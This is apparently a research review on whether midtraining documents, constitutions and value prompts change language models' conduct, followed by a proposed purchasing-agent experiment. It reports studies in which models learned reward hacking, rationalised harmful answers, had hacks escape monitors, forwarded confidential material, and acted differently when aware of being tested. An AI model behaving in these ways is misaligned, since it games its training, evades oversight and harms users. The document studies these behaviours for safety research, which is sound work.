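*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how fragile midtraining can be. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A clerk can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen by the charter was also the cheapest.

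When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time.

This is less strange than it looks. Saving money explains all 8,192 assignments in the second set, while the charter explains only 98% of them. Treat the two motives as competing explanations, with odds of 9 to 1 for the charter after midtraining. An assignment that fits both equally well leaves the odds alone. One that favours saving money by a factor of r divides them by r, so after n such assignments

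odds for the charter = 9 / rⁿ

If r is only 1.025, 164 assignments lower the odds for the charter to about 0.16, a 14% chance. This calculation shows how a few informative examples can outweigh thousands of ambiguous ones, although fine-tuning doesn't literally work this way.

The conflicting assignments also made the model follow the charter less and less as the charter's crew became more expensive. Without them, it kept to the charter even as the extra cost rose. A purchasing agent could easily learn to do the same from a few old orders in which someone overrode the environmental policy to save money.

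The model's statements about the charter hardly changed. Both versions could explain its rules, and they claimed to prefer rule-following over profit at about the same rate. One version followed the charter seven times as often as the other, but interviewing them would have given an auditor no reason to expect this difference.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments.

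| Subject of the documents | Model | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Qwen, 32B | Conversations that follow the spec | Far fewer harmful actions |
| Claude's constitution | Small Claude model | General examples, then rewards for harmlessness | Improvement lasted |
| AIs facing temptation | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning, no safety training | No average effect in agentic tests |
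| Reward hacking as acceptable | Llama 3.3 70B | Rewards for hacking | View adopted, misalignment rose |
| Shipping charter | GLM-4.5-Air | 2% conflicting examples | View kept, behaviour reversed |
| Compassion for animals | Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated instructions | Advantage disappeared |

The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, whereas 41 million were enough for Li and colleagues in an experiment that varied the amount of fine-tuning. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the Qwen models are in the middle of the size range. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, suggest that the order of training matters. The order may partly explain their own result, but the models at OpenAI and in the charter experiment were trained on their documents before they became assistants and still lost the effect.

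Whether the later training supports the documents explains the results better. In the two successes, it rewarded or demonstrated the same kind of conduct as the documents. In the animal experiment and at OpenAI, it mostly didn't address the documents' subject matter, and in the charter experiment a small part of it contradicted them. Documents can sometimes work without this support, though, because stories about well-behaved AIs also improved Claude when only a small, general set of conversations followed.

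*Shallow Beliefs* fits this explanation less well, because rewarding a model for hacking is consistent with documents that call hacking acceptable. Jose and Stastny argue that the documents had to break the model's existing association between cheating and being a bad character, and that this is harder than forming a new association. To test the idea, they trained a model on documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results. After the model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices more often. Hacking training without the documents had no such effect. The experiment supports their explanation, but it compares only two topics, and reward hacking may be unusually closely associated with misconduct in the text that models learn from.

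The choice of test explains some of the remaining disagreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings. They conflict less on blackmail, which is one of the main tests behind Anthropic's results and the only chat test on which OpenAI's copy with good examples clearly did better than the one with bad examples.

### Training on one value and measuring the rest

A developer who trains a model to be thrifty also needs to know whether this changes its honesty. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained a separate copy of each of four models on each of 49 of them. They then measured every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well each response fitted a given value.

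Let a be the original model's average score on a value and a′ the score after training on some value, perhaps a different one. The effect G is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

G is therefore the share of the possible gain or loss that training produced. A G of 0.5 means training closed half the gap to a perfect score, and a G of −1 means the model never acts on the value after training. In an invented example, a model scores 0.5 on honesty, 0.4 on thrift and 0.6 on nature before training. Training it on honesty changes these scores to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.75, while training it on thrift instead changes them to 0.45, 0.7 and 0.3.

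| Trained on | Honesty | Thrift | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .80 | 0 | .38 |
| Thrift | −.10 | .50 | −.50 |

This small grid is a generalisation matrix. The real matrices have 49 rows and 66 columns, with one matrix for each combination of model and training method. In the example, a company that wanted a thrifty purchasing agent would have unintentionally halved the agent's concern for nature.

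Liu and colleagues found that the similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other (a correlation of .05). The similarity of the model's internal activations when it responds in line with each value was a better predictor (.45). The highest correlation any similarity measure could reach was about .89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect thrift differently from how training on thrift affects honesty.

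Training a model on one value also changes how it handles others, but in ways that can't be predicted from the wording of a constitution. The activations may reflect a shared manner of responding, such as caution or warmth, more than a shared principle. The evidence comes from responses to written scenarios, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds when a model acts through tools.

Even a single trained disposition can carry over to some situations more than others. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma models trained to be cautious with money were also cautious with computing time, but less so with human lives or another person's money. The training itself worked much better on some model families than others.

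### The same rules with different reasons

If values guide conduct, a rule that rests on a value should hold up better than a rule without one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: tell the truth, refuse to help with serious harm, do tasks properly instead of exploiting how they are scored, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons. Another required the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third, which was value-grounded, derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because the world has to trust American AI.

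The researchers trained models on each constitution using documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models clearly learned the intended preferences, nearly always picking the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, one cited its constitution and another cited American interests, as intended. The researchers then ran a modified version of the agentic misalignment tests.

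| Model | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Before character training | 2.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 3.7% |
| Rules without reasons | 6.5% |
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 9.6% |

None of the three constitutions made the model safer than it was at the start. The two that gave no value behind the rules made it measurably less safe, and the one grounded in a value produced no statistically detectable change. Each constitution had only one training run, so some of the differences between them may be luck. Khursheed and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any constitution across their other tests and concluded that the reasons behind the rules made little difference.

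In one sample, the system prompt gave the model with assigned rules the goal of serving Chinese interests, and the model forwarded confidential material on request. The starting model refused. Training a model to obey rules because someone assigned them may also make it more willing to obey other assignments, although one sample is weak evidence for this.

Next, the researchers rewarded the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the delay.

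The character-trained models still referred to their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". For the original model, given the same rewards, the figure was 34%. Among the character-trained models, the rate didn't depend on which constitution a model had learned.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded hacking in coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to hack, and in one of two coding tests, monitors caught fewer of their hacks than of the original model's. But on simple writing tasks unlike those in the training, they cheated about half as often as the original model, so character training still had some influence on tasks where hacking hadn't been rewarded.

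### The value or the examples

Like a value prompt, training documents may change a model's behaviour either through a value or directly. For example, a document about a clerk who follows the charter describes what the clerk cares about, but it may also show which crew the clerk picked. A model could learn to pick the same crew without learning the value.

Baines and colleagues tried to separate the two. They ran a version of the experiment in which every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The other two were covered only in the documents. The documents raised GLM's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. When the researchers replaced worked cases of the two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models, so some of it had come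 from the worked cases. The rest may come from a motive, though a model can learn what a good clerk does even from a general description.

This objection may also apply to the cheese experiment, even though the fine-tuning contained no preferences about art. The consequentialist hackers in *Shallow Beliefs* came from the same steps. Documents paired two traits, later training taught one, and the other appeared. Hacking a coding test doesn't follow from judging acts by their results; the model had simply learned that the two go together. A liking for cheap art could likewise appear with a liking for cream cheese because both belong to the character in the documents, without either depending on a value. The training itself would then have given the two preferences a common cause.

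Kutasov and colleagues report that, among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models differed in how much document training they had received, and more of that training could have improved memory and behaviour separately.

Better evidence comes from training models on the same conduct with different reasons. Anthropic's similar scenarios come close to this, since the training responses all refused to do harm, with or without ethical reasoning. Adding the reasoning to the responses cut harmful actions from 15% to 3%. But the three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b also differed mainly in their reasons, and those differences hardly affected the model's behaviour.

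One possible explanation is where the reasons appeared. Claude's training data included them in the response, as part of reaching a decision, so the model may have learned to think through the ethics before acting. All three versions of gpt-oss-20b learned to consult their rules as they reasoned, whatever the justification for those rules. The values also differed, and concern for the people affected is a more direct reason not to hurt them than concern for America's reputation.

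Later training provides some further evidence that the value-grounded model's taste in cheese didn't rest on its loyalty to America. Its constitution presents its rules as consequences of that loyalty: "the principles are what it looks like in practice". If the taste had depended on the loyalty, the two should have faded together. But further reinforcement learning often weakened the character-trained models' preference for American companies, even when it didn't reward the opposite, while their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. Khursheed and colleagues describe this pattern for the models as a group, but no constitution consistently preserved preferences better than the others.

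## How to design an experiment that would settle the question

Each of the main experiments lacks a feature that another has, such as separate conversations, an attempt to change the value, or a measure of the value that doesn't come from the behaviour. A single study of the purchasing agent could combine all of these features.

Nobody has run the study described below. Steps taken from published work are credited to their source. Everything else is a proposal, including the tenders, the prices and the rules for interpreting the results.

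### The tender

A client asks the agent to buy 120 office chairs by Friday, within a budget, and doesn't mention the environment. The agent has two bids and a tool for placing the order. Each bid has a page about the firm's history and an annex giving the emissions from making the chairs.

In each tender, one supplier pollutes less than the other, and one is an old family firm while the other is new. Software assigns these two features independently, so the cleaner supplier is also the family firm in half the tenders. The share of orders that goes to the cleaner supplier should express concern for nature, and the share that goes to the family firm should express tradition. Schwartz counts concern for nature as part of universalism. On his circle of values, tradition lies about midway between universalism's neighbours and its opposites, so the theory predicts little connection between concern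 for nature and tradition.

The cleaner supplier charges the same as the other, or 5%, 10%, 20% or 35% more. Varying the price difference shows how much of the client's money the agent will spend to cut emissions, but it can also change what the agent infers about the bids. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model, told that a product cost $8 instead of $5, inferred that competitors' prices had changed too. Its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. The purchasing agent might likewise infer that more expensive chairs are better, so both bids should include the same quality test results. Lin adds that spelling out such details can make them unnaturally prominent, so a pilot study should compare tenders with and without them.

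The software also records whether the agent opened the emissions annex, and which freight and packaging it chose.

### Two unlike measures of the value

The first measure is a set of ratings about nature and tradition. Half the items should be reverse-keyed, as Meyer and colleagues recommend. The tenders should be balanced too, with the cleaner bid listed first in half of them and labelled "Supplier A" in half.

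The second measure is a set of choices between outcomes that people approve of about equally, such as a cleaner river and fifty new jobs.

A single measure can look sound and still be misleading. Contreras tested 25 models for the same tendencies using both rating items and items that describe a scenario and offer four options. The rating items looked highly reliable on their own, but the two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07.

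Both measures need several paraphrases, shuffled options and a "no preference" answer, with a forced version alongside.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of reliability for language models. A model should answer similarly when it gets the same question in a new conversation, when the question is reworded, and when the sampling settings or the model version change. Setting the sampling temperature to zero helps only with the first kind, and even then identical requests can produce different outputs.

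Lin suggests repeating a questionnaire until the 95% interval around the average is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 from run to run, that takes (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.2)², or about 62 runs.

### Separate conversations and separate wording

The value questions, the opinion questions and the tenders need separate conversations to avoid the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues found. They should also share no wording. The value questions could mention rivers and forests, the opinion questions fuel duty and fishing quotas, and the bids only kilograms of carbon dioxide. Different people should write the three sets without seeing one another's work. Otherwise a model that only reacts to the word "green" might seem to have a value that guides its answers in all three.

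If the ratings predict opinions but not orders, the link may be limited to what the model says.

The software logs each order, so nobody has to judge it. Written opinions need raters, who shouldn't know which model wrote the text or what the researchers had done to that model. Language models can rate thousands of texts cheaply, but people should check a sample. In Contreras's study, the language models' ratings of wordiness correlated .87 with the number of words, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Contreras also didn't let a language model rate models made by its own developer, which is a sensible rule here too.

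### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose models with high nature ratings place more clean orders. If models with high tradition ratings place just as many, the link has little to do with nature. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a systematic way to check for this. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. Separating their effects takes at least two of each.

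One example uses 1934 data from students who rated one another. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may mostly have reflected a general impression of each classmate.

The table shows an invented matrix for the purchasing study. Each number is a correlation across models, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

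| | Nature, ratings | Tradition, ratings | Nature, choices | Tradition, choices | Nature, orders | Tradition, orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, ratings | (.80) | | | | | |
| Tradition, ratings | .45 | (.75) | | | | |
| Nature, choices | .55 | .15 | (.70) | | | |
| Tradition, choices | .12 | .50 | .20 | (.70) | | |
| Nature, orders | .35 | .08 | .40 | .05 | (.60) | |
| Tradition, orders | .06 | .30 | .04 | .33 | .10 | (.65) |

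Campbell and Fiske set four requirements.

1. Different measures of the same value correlate clearly above zero. For nature, the correlations are .55, .35 and .40.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different values measured in different ways. The .35 between nature ratings and clean orders easily exceeds the .08 and .06 in the same block.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different values measured in the same way.
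4. The values relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. Checking this takes at least three values, so a full study should add another, such as novelty.

The nature ratings fail the third requirement because they correlate more strongly with tradition ratings (.45) than with clean orders (.35), so the rating format still has a large influence on them. The paired choices pass because they correlate .40 with clean orders, which is higher than the correlation between the two kinds of choice (.20) and between the two kinds of order (.10).

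The first requirement is easy to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to language models playing simulated users with assigned personalities. Different measures of the same trait correlated significantly in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests met all three. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were among the hardest traits to tell apart from others, perhaps because they resemble each other. Neighbouring values could also be hard to tell apart, which is another reason to compare nature with tradition.

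The methods also have to differ enough. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required the correlation between two measures of a trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by more than .40 on average. That is a demanding rule, but both measures were questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske define validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible, and regard agreement between similar methods as closer to reliability. By that standard, a correlation between paired choices and real orders is much stronger evidence of validity than a correlation between two questionnaires.

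Unreliable measures can fail these comparisons even when they measure the right thing. Marsh and colleagues extended the method to latent correlations, which estimate how closely measures would agree without measurement error.

### Raising and lowering the value

Campbell and Fiske developed their method for correlations, but the same reasoning can apply to an experiment. Changing a model's concern for nature should change the behaviours that express that concern, but not those that express tradition. In the invented results below, each group of runs has a different text in its prompt, and all the texts are the same length.

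| Added text | Nature rating | Clean orders | Family-firm orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Nature matters a great deal | 4.8 | 61% | 51% |
| Nature matters little | 3.1 | 39% | 50% |
| Tradition matters a great deal | 4.0 | 50% | 62% |
| Order from the supplier with the lowest emissions | 4.1 | 96% | 49% |

The neutral text has to be as long as the others because, as Lin points out, length alone can affect a model's output. The text that plays down nature also mentions nature, so if both nature texts increase clean orders, the agent is reacting to the topic rather than the value. The tradition text shows whether talk of any value makes the agent more willing to spend the client's money on principle.

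Directly telling the agent to order the cleaner chairs shows how often it can find and order them. Its freight and packaging choices then help to distinguish acting on a value from following an instruction.

Before looking at the orders, the researchers need to confirm that the texts changed the value. They can do this by using both measures in separate conversations that contain the same text. If neither measure shows a change, unchanged orders are no evidence against an influence.

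Even when a text changes both measures, the agent may have read it as a hint about what the client wants. A single text can't separate the effect of the value from that of the hint, but several texts of different strength can help. Suppose three texts raise the nature rating by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 points and the share of clean orders by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Clean orders then rise by 12.5 percentage points for each point of the rating, which leaves no increase for a hint to explain. If all three texts instead raise clean orders by 10 percentage points, the change in the rating probably didn't cause the increase. This reasoning assumes that stronger texts don't also give stronger hints.

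Training would be a better test because it leaves no hint in the conversation. Researchers could train some copies of an open model on essays about why nature matters and others on essays about why it matters little. None of the essays would mention purchasing, companies or AI. Each set of essays would need several copies, because the results of training runs can differ by chance.

### Capability, refusals and awareness of testing

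Capability could create a link between ratings and orders without any influence of values. More capable models may read the annex more carefully and also answer questionnaires differently. Let r be the correlation between nature ratings and clean orders, and let a and b be their correlations with capability. The correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

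If r is .40 and both a and b are .60, only .06 remains.

To check their measure of preferences, Slama and colleagues asked models to rank the same organisations alphabetically as well as by preference. The alphabetical rankings were almost perfect and unrelated to the preference rankings, so the models could do the task and weren't just listing names in an arbitrary order. A purchasing study could do a similar check by asking the agent, in separate runs, to list the bids by emissions.

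Dropping runs that end in a refusal or a question can create a spurious effect. Suppose that 100 runs with the neutral text produce 50 clean orders and 50 polluting ones. With the nature text, 25 of the runs that would have produced polluting orders end with a question to the client instead. If the researchers drop those 25 runs, clean orders rise to 50 out of 75, or 67%, although the agent has placed no more of them. The researchers should report all 100 runs and count questions and refusals as separate outcomes. Asking the client about emissions might itself express concern for nature.

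An agent that suspects a test might order what it expects the testers to approve of. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. Buying chairs is an ordinary task, but suppliers without websites or an inbox with only one message could make the agent suspect a test. The case study compares its tests with records of real use. In this experiment, the researchers could mix records of the tenders with records of real purchases and ask the model which are tests.

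An agent may recognise a test without saying so, so checking whether it mentions being tested isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could detect whether a model was under evaluation from its internal activations. This worked for every model studied, with a best score above .7, where .5 is chance. The models' internal representations didn't always match what they wrote. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It cites steering experiments in which changing a model's awareness changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

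Betley and colleagues directly tested the effect of evaluation awareness by adding a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the bias toward the good cause in almost all the models they tested. They argue that hidden awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the bias, because a model that had already detected the test wouldn't have reacted to the sentence. This is reasonable, but the sentence also described the prompt as "designed to test your behavior", which a model could take as a warning to be careful.

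The purchasing study could add a plainer sentence to half the runs in every group, saying only that the suppliers are simulated. If the nature text raises clean orders by 11 points with or without this sentence, awareness of the simulation is a poor explanation for the increase. If the effect appears only with the sentence, the agent may be performing for the testers. The researchers should also check whether the nature text makes the agent more suspicious that it is being tested than the neutral text does.

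### How many models and how many runs

Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how that model behaves but no information about how much models differ, because every run shares the same training. Similarly, measuring one person's height a thousand times doesn't show how much height varies between people.

Didenko and colleagues cite a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish that shows the cost. If each model has m runs, and runs of the same model correlate ρ with one another, the number of independent observations is the total number of runs divided by

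1 + ρ(m − 1)

Ten models with 200 runs each produce 2,000 results. If the correlation between results from the same model (ρ) is .5, these provide about as much information as 20 independent observations, and increasing the number of runs to 2,000 per model barely changes that.

To test whether ratings predict orders across models, the researchers therefore have to count models. A correlation across N models is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

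t / √(t² + N − 2)

where t is the critical value from the t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten models, t is 2.306 and the threshold is about .63. A true correlation of .3 would usually go unnoticed. The number of models that gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is roughly

((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For r = .3, z is .31 and the answer is about 85 models.

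Even 85 models may be too few, because models from the same developer resemble one another. If the 85 came from 17 developers, with five models each, and models from the same developer correlated at .5, Kish's formula would give the equivalent of about 28 independent observations. To address this, Contreras dropped each developer's models in turn to see whether the conclusions changed. Didenko and colleagues warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

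Few research groups could test 85 unrelated models. Training copies of one model to hold values of different strengths would provide more variation, but the results would apply only to that model.

The experiment with added texts is easier to make large enough, because it asks whether a text changes the orders of a given model. There, the researchers count tenders. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes a standard calculation for two percentages. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

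(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Suppose that the cleaner supplier costs 35% more, and the agent chooses it 3% of the time with the neutral text and 5% with the nature text. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,500 runs per group. The same change in the odds at a price where the agent is evenly split would raise clean orders from 50% to 63%, which takes only about 225. Most tenders should therefore use prices at which the agent picks each supplier about half the time.

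These figures assume a new tender for every run. Repeating the same tender adds less information. In an example from Miller's (2024) *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Ignoring which runs share a tender can also make the margin of error too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by ignoring that grouping.

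Miller also recommends giving both sides of a comparison the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. If an agent's results on the same tender have a correlation of .5 between two texts, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference between the two texts.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if an agent places no clean orders in 30 tenders, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the true rate could easily be 5%.

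### Correcting for unreliable measures

Suppose that the researchers do find 85 independent models, and that nature ratings correlate .30 with clean orders. If the ratings have a reliability of .5 and the orders .6, the estimated correlation without measurement error is

.30 / √(.5 × .6) = .55

The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% interval around .30 runs from about .09 to .48. Dividing both ends by the same number widens the interval to .17 to .88, and this assumes the reliabilities are exactly right.

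The .55 estimates how closely the underlying tendencies are related, so it is the correlation to use when deciding between the views. A company that picks an agent by its actual rating has to base its forecast on the .30. The reliability estimate has to account for every source of error, and if the researchers only repeat identical questions, they will miss the changes caused by new wordings and correct too little.

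Because extra runs are easy to do, researchers could also keep trying prompts until one gave the result they wanted. Lin recommends registering the plan for the measures first, then the plan for the main experiment once the measures have passed. Researchers should choose a few main tests in advance and correct for running more than one. With three tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the largest with .05. They should also alternate runs from all groups, because a provider can update a model without notice halfway through.

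### What each result would mean

The registered plan should also say how the researchers will interpret each pattern of results. The table proposes one set of interpretations.

| Result | View it favours | What would count against that view |
|---|---|---|
| Both nature measures predict clean orders. Raising the value increases these orders, lowering it reduces them, and family-firm orders stay the same. Trained copies show the same pattern. | Models have values that guide their choices | Both measures of the value change clearly, but orders don't |
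| Nature ratings agree more with tradition ratings than with nature choices or clean orders, even after averaging over wordings | The measured values are products of the questionnaire | The ratings predict orders in tenders that share no wording with them |
| The link holds only at some prices or in some models, and the researchers predicted which ones | Values predict behaviour only under certain conditions | The link appears where they predicted none, or is missing where they predicted one |
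| Ratings predict orders, but changing the value doesn't change orders | Ratings and orders have a common cause | A larger change in the value does change orders |
| The nature text changes orders but not freight or packaging, and trained copies show no effect | The agent treats the text as an instruction | Trained copies also buy more from clean suppliers |
| The effect appears only when the agent knows that the suppliers are simulated | The agent behaves differently because of the test | The effect is the same size without that knowledge |
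| Reliable measures of the value don't predict orders, and changing the value has no effect, although the agent follows the direct instruction | Expressed values have little influence on purchasing | The margins of error are wide enough to include a useful effect |
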